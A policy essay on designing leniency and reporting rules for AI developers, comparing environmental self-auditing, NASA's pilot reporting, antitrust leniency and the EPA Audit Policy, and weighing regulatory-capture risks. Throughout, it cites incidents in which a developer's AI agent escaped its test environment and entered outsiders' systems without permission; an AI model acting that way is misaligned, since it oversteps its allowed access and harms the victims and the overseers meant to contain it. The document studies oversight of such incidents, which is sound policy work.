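A developer cannot report an incident it does not know about, and the threat of a fine may discourage it from looking. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the brewer Coors reviewed its own emissions in Colorado and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then used Coors's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines, though officials would never have discovered the violations without the company's review.

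An internal investigation creates documents and informs employees, which makes the government more likely to discover the harm. A developer that reads six months of old logs may therefore increase its expected fine before it has decided whether to report. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that ordinary penalties based on harm lead companies to investigate too little, even if those penalties would give companies that already knew about the harm the right incentive to fix it.

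They propose charging less when the government's evidence comes from the company's own investigation. In their example, the government catches 30 per cent of firms that investigate themselves and 15 per cent of firms that do not. It finds a revealing internal document in 70 per cent of the cases against firms that investigated, but in only 20 per cent of the others. Suppose the harm is $30 million, and the government charges $40 million when it has such a document and $240 million when it does not. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its sums work only with one and a third.)

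| | Firm that investigated | Firm that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Caught with a document | 21% × $40 million = $8.4 million | 3% × $40 million = $1.2 million |
| Caught without one | 9% × $240 million = $21.6 million | 12% × $240 million = $28.8 million |
| Average fine | $30 million | $30 million |

Investigating no longer raises the firm's average fine, and a firm that finds the problem can avoid the fine by fixing it. For AI, however, an agency would need reliable detection rates, which it can't get from a few incidents at a few companies. A cruder version is more practical. The agency could fine a developer much less when the developer's own monitoring found the break-in than when the victim did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a related approach, in which developers that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them can receive reduced penalties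 or immunity.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also argue that protecting companies' investigations need not weaken prevention, because the government can maintain deterrence by raising fines for companies that did not investigate. However, they warn that firms may disclose minor violations to divert attention from serious ones, so an agency should not stop examining a developer merely because it reports often.

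### Harm beyond the company's assets

A fine cannot take more than a company owns. If a developer with $20 billion in assets caused $200 billion of harm, and there was a 20 per cent chance that investigators would trace the harm to it, the highest penalty that would induce it to report would be $4 billion, or 2 per cent of the damage. Heyes cites evidence that some corporations make this problem worse by placing their most hazardous work in subsidiaries with few assets. An agreement with an AI developer should therefore bind its parent company too.

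A catastrophe would probably be hard to hide, so reports of the near misses that precede one are more useful. But a near miss may bring no fine or damages, so the government may have no penalty to reduce in exchange for a report. Some developers might report anyway to warn others about a shared danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters have a common interest in reducing. Otherwise, the government needs to make reporting near misses mandatory and fine developers that don't comply.

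Haykel leaves catastrophic harm out of his analysis but points to work on it by the law professor Gabriel Weil. Weil has proposed punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of uninsurable catastrophe, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. His proposal would give developers more reason to be careful, but it would also make those smaller accidents far more expensive to report.

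### Harm to the company's reputation

A developer may worry more about customers and investors than about a fine. Suppose public knowledge of the incident would cost it another $30 million in lost business. With a 30 per cent chance of private damages, silence costs $24 million on average, while a report that becomes public costs $42 million even with full federal immunity. The Justice Department would publish a declination, so a developer that seeks one has to expect this loss.

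Concern for its reputation can also give a company a reason to report, if customers mind concealment more than the incident itself. If customers would withdraw $10 million of business after a prompt public report but $100 million after a cover-up, silence costs the company $38 million and reporting costs it $22 million. The government could then keep a penalty of up to $16 million for a company that reports without making reporting cost more than silence.

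## Judging from aviation, antitrust and environmental reporting

Three federal programmes have offered lighter treatment in return for reports for decades, and their results can be compared with the invented figures in the previous section. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, members of price-fixing cartels confess to the Justice Department, and polluters disclose violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The programmes' records suggest that protection brings in many reports of small errors, but that companies confess to serious violations mainly when they expect someone else to reveal them.

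### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. An AI developer that has just learned how its agent escaped is in much the same position.

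The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in May 1975 and within a year handed it to NASA, which cannot penalise pilots. The FAA recognised that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the programme, according to a passage quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Two analysts screen it within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted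 X so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. One is a use restriction: NASA (2021) explains that the FAA will not use a qualifying report, or information derived from it, for discipline. The other is a waiver of sanctions, which matters when the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, such as from radar. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reproduces the conditions:

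- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The last condition contains the "should have known" wording that the suggested terms for AI incidents exclude. The wording does less harm in aviation because a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude usually finds out within minutes. A pilot who is unsure can also file a report in about half an hour and lose nothing. Deciding whether to report is much harder for a developer that discovers a break-in from three months earlier.

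### Why the number of reports says little about safety

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the programme's first years and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, although February's total was 8,846. It had collected over 2.3 million reports since 1976.

Part of the growth probably comes from easier paperwork. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates that the aviation system receives 126,000 reports a year. Airlines forward 107,100 of those, or 85 per cent, from reports their staff have already made to them. The number of reports also depends on how much flying there is. It fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is not evidence that pilots became more careful.

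Analysts cannot use these reports to estimate how often a mistake happens either, because people choose whether to send one. The National Academies explain that such estimates need a sample selected with known probabilities. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify what people report. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

Specific safety fixes provide better evidence. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, and the reports it collects contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation during critical stages of a flight. The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, so preventing even a few accidents would make the programme worthwhile.

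### What happened when an airline reported itself

Reports to NASA come from individuals, but an AI developer is more like an airline. Airlines disclose their violations directly to the FAA under a separate programme, which has a worse record than NASA's.

On 14 March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 aircraft. It told an FAA inspector the next day. FAA rules required the airline to ground the aircraft, but the inspector instead encouraged it to file a voluntary disclosure, which would spare it a penalty. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the aircraft made 1,451 more flights over eight days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

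The FAA had already accepted several disclosures from Southwest about similar lapses. The airline violated four safety directives a total of eight times between December 2006 and the inspector general's report in June 2008. The FAA was supposed to accept a disclosure only if the airline had a comprehensive solution, but it did not make sure that Southwest had one. The inspector general recommended that a supervisor review each disclosure and that inspectors verify the repair. An FAA investigation later found that the office overseeing Southwest had again wrongly accepted several events into a voluntary disclosure programme, including two accidents in 2019.

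Under the suggested AI terms, a developer loses protection if it misses its repair deadline and the same flaw then causes another incident. Judging from Southwest's record, this term would achieve little unless an official who had not negotiated the deal checked the repair.

### Racing to confess to a cartel

Only the first cartel member to confess to the Antitrust Division gets full leniency. The others can plead guilty in return for a smaller fine, but they are still convicted. The Division has had a leniency policy since 1978, but at first it kept so much discretion that companies could not predict what they would get for confessing, and only about one a year applied.

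In August 1993 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel that the Division was not already investigating, provided the company met the programme's conditions. The Division also allowed leniency after an investigation had begun and protected employees who cooperated. Applications rose to about one a month. The Stolt-Nielsen case later tested how firmly the Division would honour its leniency agreements.

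The first-reporter rule makes a company worry about its partners as well as the government. Even if investigators have almost no chance of finding the cartel, a member may confess because it expects another member to do so. In one laboratory experiment with leniency, high fines strongly deterred cartels even when the chance of outside detection was zero, apparently because participants feared betrayal by their partners.

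Congress later reduced the private damages that a confession can bring. A cartel member can normally be held liable for three times the losses caused by the entire cartel. Under a 2004 law, which Congress made permanent in 2020, a company that wins leniency and helps the victims with their lawsuits owes only the actual losses from its own sales. If its customers lost $10 million and the cartel's customers lost $50 million in total, the most it can owe falls from $150 million to $10 million. The other members remain liable for the rest.

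The same law that made confessing cheaper also raised the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million, so staying silent could cost a company more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, nevertheless found in 2011 that the number of applications had barely changed. More of the successful applicants were reporting cartels that the Division was not already investigating, which is arguably a better result than a rise in applications.

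Congress could not easily extend the antitrust damages rule to AI. Victims who sue for negligence after an AI agent escapes generally recover only their actual losses, so any reduction would come out of their compensation, and there may be no other wrongdoer to pay the difference.

### Measuring cartels that nobody has found

Researchers cannot count secret cartels, so they infer a reform's effects from the cartels that investigators discover. Suppose there are 100 cartels and investigators find 10 per cent of them each year. If a reform doubles that rate to 20 per cent, discoveries jump from 10 to 20. If the reform also deters new cartels, and only 40 remain a few years later, discoveries fall to 8. A jump followed by a fall below the old level is therefore a sign that the reform improved both detection and deterrence.

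In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) looked for this pattern in every indictment and information report (a form of criminal charge) that the department issued in cartel cases over 20 years. Cartel discoveries rose around the 1993 reform and then fell below their pre-reform level, which is consistent with better detection and less collusion. But the study covers one reform in one country, and the later fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide, or that prosecutors were spending their time on fewer, larger cases.

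Other results are mixed. Research on more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 found no significant effect of stronger leniency on how quickly cartels broke up, though fewer may have formed. A study of the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme found no evidence that it made collusion harder.

The broadest comparison, *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, covers companies in 63 countries and territories from 1990 to 2012. Governments adopted leniency at different times, so a single coincidence is less likely to explain the results. Leniency led to more detected cartels and lower profit margins, but companies responded by buying other firms, which can restore some of their lost market power.

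In many countries, leniency applications have fallen since about 2015. Lawyers often blame the private lawsuits that follow a confession, but successful deterrence would produce the same decline, and so would weak enforcement that left companies with little to fear. If few companies came forward in a given year, an AI agency would have the same difficulty knowing why. The Antitrust Division made its leniency terms stricter in 2022 by requiring applicants to report promptly once they discover the violation.

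### What polluters disclosed to the EPA

The EPA's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, resembles the proposed AI bargain most closely, because a single company reports its own violation to the agency that could penalise it. The company must report the violation within 21 days of discovery, before the government or a private plaintiff prompts it, and correct the problem within 60 days. It must also cooperate and take steps to prevent a recurrence. Violations that are repeated, or that cause or may cause serious harm, do not qualify.

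An EPA fine has two parts. The "gravity" part punishes the violation, and the "economic benefit" part takes away what the company saved by breaking the rule. The EPA waives all of the gravity part if the company found the violation through a systematic audit programme, or 75 per cent if the company found it another way. The EPA can still collect the economic benefit part. The company also gets a loose assurance that the EPA will not recommend prosecution.

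The EPA called use of the policy "widespread", citing about 670 organisations that had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, used case records from 1994 to 1999 to compare the disclosed violations with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement.

| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Ordinary administrative cases | Ordinary court cases |
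|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in the data | About 3,400 | About 19,700 | 1,622 |
| Share that were reporting or record-keeping failures | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 17 per cent of the two kinds of ordinary case combined. Companies rarely disclosed actual pollution. The telephone company GTE alone disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities, and 511 of those violations were failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

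Fines are an imperfect measure of seriousness, and about half of the ordinary cases had no recorded fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that their conclusion held even if they counted the missing fines as zero. More importantly, the data would miss a company that audited itself, fixed a serious leak and told nobody, so the policy may have done more good than the disclosures suggest.

The structure of the fine may explain why the disclosures were so minor. If *x* is the gravity share of the fine and *p* is the chance that the EPA will find the violation, a company that reports pays 1 − *x* of the fine, while a company that stays silent pays *p* of it on average. So a company reports only if *x* is greater than 1 − *p*. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the gravity share must be more than 80 per cent.

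GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, and the EPA waived the other $2.38 million, or 98 per cent of the total. But a factory that has put off buying expensive pollution controls may have saved millions, which it would have to pay if it confessed. An AI agency that recovered whatever a developer had saved by skimping on isolation could likewise receive plenty of reports about late paperwork and few about dangerous tests. If it waived those savings, however, developers would have less reason to spend the money on isolation.

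### Whether inspections bring in disclosures

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) used data on the Audit Policy to examine what prompted companies to come forward. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, brought an enforcement case against them, or targeted them for extra scrutiny. A voluntary programme may therefore depend on a good deal of enforcement.

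*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reached the opposite conclusion, that inspections and enforcement did not appear to increase disclosure. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that did not use the policy but had been caught breaking environmental law. This choice of comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. Regulators had evidently been paying attention to the companies they caught, and if both groups had been inspected often, comparing them would tend to hide the effect of inspections. Like Pfaff and Sanchirico, the study found that companies mostly disclosed reporting failures. It also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

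*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that disclosed violations, and that these companies' compliance and environmental performance then improved. The companies had chosen to take part, so new management could have caused both the disclosure and the improvement. An early draft, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), raised the possibility that inspectors might also record fewer violations at a company they trust. A 2008 version partly answers this concern, because it also found fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. But the benefits appeared only at facilities with clean records, so an agency should be slow to relax its scrutiny of a developer that has had several escapes.

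Guerrero and Innes's study of state environmental audit laws is the most relevant to how broad an enforcement shield should be. Some states kept companies' environmental audits out of court or gave limited immunity for violations the audits uncovered, while others gave much broader immunity. Comparing industries across states from 1989 to 2003, Guerrero and Innes found that limited protection tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it, apparently because companies had less reason to prevent violations. States may have differed in other ways that affected pollution, but the result matches the theory that full immunity can make companies less careful.

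### Applying the evidence to a handful of AI developers

NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because the pilot is one of hundreds of thousands. There are so few leading AI developers that a description of the model and the test would often identify the company. An AI programme therefore cannot rely on anonymity to protect developers, and must restrict the use of their reports in enforcement even when everyone knows who sent them.

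Antitrust leniency encourages cartel members to race to report first, which also works poorly when a developer has no accomplice. The closest substitutes are other people who may know about an escape, such as an engineer, an outside tester or the victim. An agency could reserve full protection for developers that report before any of them do. That would discourage delay, but a developer that reported too late would have less reason to hand over the rest of its evidence, so the agency should still offer it a smaller reduction in penalties.

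Pilots usually know which rule they broke, but AI developers have no comparably settled standard for how well they must isolate a test. The EPA's experience suggests that companies prefer to disclose violations that are clear and cheap to correct, so an agency that rewarded reports of violations might mostly hear about forms that developers had filed late under state AI laws. It would learn more by asking developers to report events, such as an agent using somebody else's computer, whether or not anyone had broken the law.

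Serious AI incidents are also much rarer than aviation mistakes. NASA can look for patterns in thousands of unverified reports, but an office that receives a dozen a year has to investigate each one, much as investigators would a plane crash. That requires staff who can read a developer's logs and recognise when something is missing.

AI differs most from these fields in how regulators detect violations. Controllers watch aircraft on radar, and EPA inspectors visit factories. The FTC can demand an AI developer's documents, but it needs a reason to ask, and no federal agency routinely inspects developers' tests. If Short and Toffel are right about inspections, a federal promise of leniency will produce few serious disclosures until someone starts inspecting developers.

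### A protected database or a duty to report

Several groups want the federal government to run a national database of AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Companies would have to report the most serious events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists, the Center for Data Innovation and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI have also supported a national database.

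Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objected that sweeping reporting requirements would burden companies and collect information of little use. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits, and that a proposal with that effect would be unlikely to succeed.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that participation would reduce legal risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements could prove that it had acted reasonably. That is true, but a company that read about a flaw in the database and did nothing would have given plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the flaw. Participation alone is therefore a weak defence, and a database still needs legal limits on how people can use the reports.

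In June 2026, McGregor wrote that after eight years, companies and governments had not contributed to a shared body of incident data as he had hoped. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already collect data on software vulnerabilities and companies accept the practice. A record of harms would be harder to get through Congress because it looks more like evidence for a product-liability suit. He pointed to H.R. 9333, a House bill introduced that month, which would define kinds of AI incident and begin with voluntary reporting. An agent's break-in is a security incident by any ordinary definition, so a database that started with security incidents would cover the events of July, but it would miss many other harms, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot.

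In aviation, a common model for these proposals, reporting the worst events is mandatory. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and the FAA's waiver excludes accidents. Companies must likewise report large releases of hazardous substances to the federal government at once. The voluntary programmes supplement those duties. Under a purely voluntary AI programme, developers could choose whether to report comparable events.

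A duty to report has its own weaknesses. A developer that does not monitor its agents will have nothing to report, and an agency that cannot detect incidents will mostly penalise developers that report late, because it will not learn about those that never report. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, warns that requirements without enforcement lead to incidents being documented faster but do not prevent them. It also observes that regulators often lack the expertise to interpret what developers disclose. The experts did not settle whether a disclosure should automatically trigger regulatory action or only add to the evidence.

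The evidence favours combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Congress should require a report whenever a developer's agent enters an outsider's system without permission, since that test is fairly clear and the victim may need help. Escapes that reach no outside system, and other near misses, could go to a voluntary programme run by a body with no enforcement powers. NIST would be a good choice. Both kinds of report should carry a use restriction, as reports do under the 2022 law on cyber incidents.

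Until Congress acts, a federal agency can run only the voluntary part, by promising leniency. It should judge its success by listing the incidents that came to light through victims, employees or journalists and counting how many the developer had already reported. This is a better test than the total number of reports, which could rise simply because developers were running more agents. If developers had reported only two of ten such incidents in a year, the agency could conclude that most serious incidents were probably still going unreported, however many near misses it had collected.

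## Testing the bargain for regulatory capture

An agency that relies on companies for reports has a reason to keep those companies happy. Critics of special treatment for AI developers fear regulatory capture, the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry by the industry's own effort. Applied to an enforcement shield, their argument runs:

1. The agency depends on the companies for information about incidents.
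2. Protection is valuable to the companies, and officials can choose who gets it.
3. The companies are few and organised, while the people their models might harm are many and mostly unorganised.
4. The terms will therefore drift towards what the companies want.

### How well the argument fits AI

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek regulation because governments can give them subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Each of these favours costs a typical voter little, so few voters learn about it, while each company stands to gain a great deal.

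Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted trucks kept small. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But limits also tended to be higher where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials cared only about the public.

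The first premise is true of AI incidents because the developer usually has the logs. The second applies most strongly to a developer already under an FTC order.

The third premise fits AI less well than it fitted trucking. The leading developers are few and have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but they often disagree about regulation. The public is also paying attention, and senators from both parties want developers to face more liability. An official would find it hard to announce an amnesty for AI companies, but much easier to slip a generous definition of "discovery" into a reporting agreement, because few outsiders would read it. Drift is therefore more likely in the wording of agreements than in the headline policy.

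Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), complain that people allege capture too readily. Under their test, the accuser must say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Even without capture, a regulator may side with a company because the company is right or because the regulator made a mistake.

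On the public evidence, the White House's shift in November does not meet this test. Policy became friendlier to companies after Bessent refused a liability exemption in September, but there is little evidence that AI developers caused the change. The clearest beneficiaries were infrastructure operators, and the public may also benefit if the offer leads to warnings. Drafts of the memo containing a developer's wording, or records of private meetings about the memo, would make the accusation of capture much stronger.

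### The argument over an antitrust waiver

Developers openly asked for a different favour, an exemption from antitrust law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

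FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded at a Georgetown University event on 15 September. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would act as "barriers to entry" that protect the incumbents. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

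The combination matters because companies that agree to slow down normally lose customers to those that don't. An agreement among leading companies benefits them only if something also holds back their competitors, such as a licence that a newcomer cannot afford. Ferguson's suspicion therefore depends heavily on whether the proposed rules would bind smaller companies.

In August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models. If Congress kept those exemptions, a slowdown would let smaller companies catch up, which a cartel would be unlikely to want. But legislators can lower the thresholds later, and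 a small company that succeeds will eventually cross them.

The most persistent accuser is David Sacks, who was White House AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company agreed with the administration in many areas and had expressed its differences in a "substantive, fact-forward way". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* traces the quarrel to SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI. Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported it.

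Sacks was just as dismissive of the waiver. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". If they thought superintelligence was dangerous, he wrote, they could agree not to build it. Such an agreement might itself break antitrust law, but each company can slow down on its own without that risk.

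Sacks's broader objection applies to any enforcement shield. In an interview with Bloomberg, summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng, he said that making a safe product is a company's basic duty and that companies should not demand an antitrust or liability exemption for doing so. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports the same general position. This objection is a good reason not to reward a developer for building a secure test environment, but a weaker reason not to reward a prompt report about an incident that the government would probably never have found.

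Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei's idea but said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. This weakens the claim that a waiver is essential, though OpenAI's willingness to act without one is not a claim that the law already allows rivals to coordinate.

Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, citing their public statements, including the remarks by Amodei and Altman. An enforcement shield would not have stopped this private suit, though the Latta amendment would protect some safety agreements.

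Rivals can already share some safety information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about attempts to copy their models. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies with a new plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue.

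But the boundaries are vague. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told them that collaboration in AI can increase competition, and that they should judge it by whether it is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that his staff discussed AI companies' information-sharing every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law is enough or the agencies need to publish clearer guidance.

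The uncertainty about antitrust law doesn't affect a developer that reports its own incident to the government, because the developer isn't making an agreement with a rival. An agency drafting an enforcement shield should therefore leave out an antitrust waiver. The deal works without one, and the waiver is the most suspicious part of the companies' requests.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the waiver campaign is at most an attempt at capture. The companies' effort is well documented, but the administration has refused so far. The columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the term for another reason, arguing that an industry does not need to capture regulations it created.

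### Whether old laws resist capture better

In September 2026, Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, made the broadest case against special treatment. Her Capitol Forum essay, *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law*, groups the antitrust waiver with requests for an AI-only regulator and the preemption of state laws. She argues that all three would free AI companies from law as it normally operates, and she calls new regulatory regimes "far easier to control than old ones".

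Her remedy is to have many enforcers. If state attorneys general and injured people can also bring cases, a company that captures a federal agency can still be sued. She credits lawsuits with making cars safer and forcing drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She also thinks liability helps prevent injuries, because investors avoid products that could bring ruinous claims.

The claim that age protects a regime from capture is doubtful. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938. In the 33 years before he wrote, it had not let any new company start a major domestic airline, and its decisions were worth a lot of money to a few established companies.

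The case for having many enforcers is stronger, and a narrow shield can accommodate it by leaving states and victims free to sue. A secrecy clause is harder to reconcile with Teachout's argument because it keeps evidence from the people she relies on to act when the agency does not. A use restriction that binds only federal enforcers, combined with a duty to tell the victim, would make it easier for those people to bring a case.

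### Evaluators who answer to the White House

An agency that accepts a developer's account of an incident needs someone to check it. The federal government's AI evaluators work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials for this claim.

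Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a similar story from the news site The Information, which said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI.

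CAISSI was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

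Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Carpenter and Moss's test again counts against calling this capture, because the published accounts show the White House, not the companies, taking control. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

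Political control could still damage the bargain. Suppose a developer promises to fix the flaw that let its agent escape, and CAISSI finds that the repair failed. If the White House has just praised the developer for coming forward, it has a reason to delay the finding. If CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House delayed it.

Private evaluators face doubts too. Sacks has questioned METR's independence, though he supports audits by evaluators who are independent of the companies. A developer that can choose its evaluator, or cut off its access, has some influence over what the evaluator is willing to write. An agency could reduce that influence by choosing the evaluator and having the developer pay the agency.

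### Letting the industry police itself

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton has said that he wants to assess AI's risks while preventing overregulation, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (AFP, 2026).

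Former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) also argues against relying on it. Industry bodies have administered a federal safe harbour for children's online privacy since 2001, which provides a useful record of self-regulation.

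Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the FTC can approve a private programme's guidelines, and a website that follows them counts as complying with the FTC's children's privacy rule. The programmes are supposed to review their members every year and discipline those that break the guidelines. The programmes also collect fees from their members, who can leave for a rival.

The largest failures took years to come to light. In 2014 the FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe, which ran one of the programmes, had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of companies displaying its privacy seals. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2017 it paid New York another $100,000 after the state's attorney general found that it had failed to check properly for illegal tracking on popular children's websites. The FTC first removed a programme from its approved list in 2021, when Aristotle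 withdrew after FTC staff raised concerns about how it monitored members.

Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 free children's Android apps in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018). About 57 per cent appeared to break the children's privacy law. The researchers found no clear sign that membership in the approved programmes had raised privacy standards among the 237 apps from member companies. Their automated tests could identify only potential violations, and some of those companies might have done worse without the programme. But the finding does not support treating members more leniently. In 2025 the FTC tightened its rule and required the programmes to publish their membership lists.

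Clayton may have a stricter model in mind. He used to chair the SEC, which oversees FINRA, the self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. Most brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA, so they cannot escape a strict decision by moving to a more lenient body. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

This arrangement would be hard to copy in AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. An AI body founded by the six companies that signed the September accord would depend on each of them for money and expertise. It could reasonably write technical standards, but a federal agency should decide for itself whether a developer has earned protection. Otherwise, the companies would control who receives a federal benefit and could withhold it from a rival.

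### Terms that only large companies can meet

A shield can favour large companies without anyone intending it. Suppose that the monitoring, lawyers and outside reviews needed to qualify cost $5 million a year. That would be less than 0.01 per cent of revenue for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $65 billion in August according to Kahn, but 25 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. The start-up would probably forgo the shield and remain exposed to penalties that its largest competitors had escaped.

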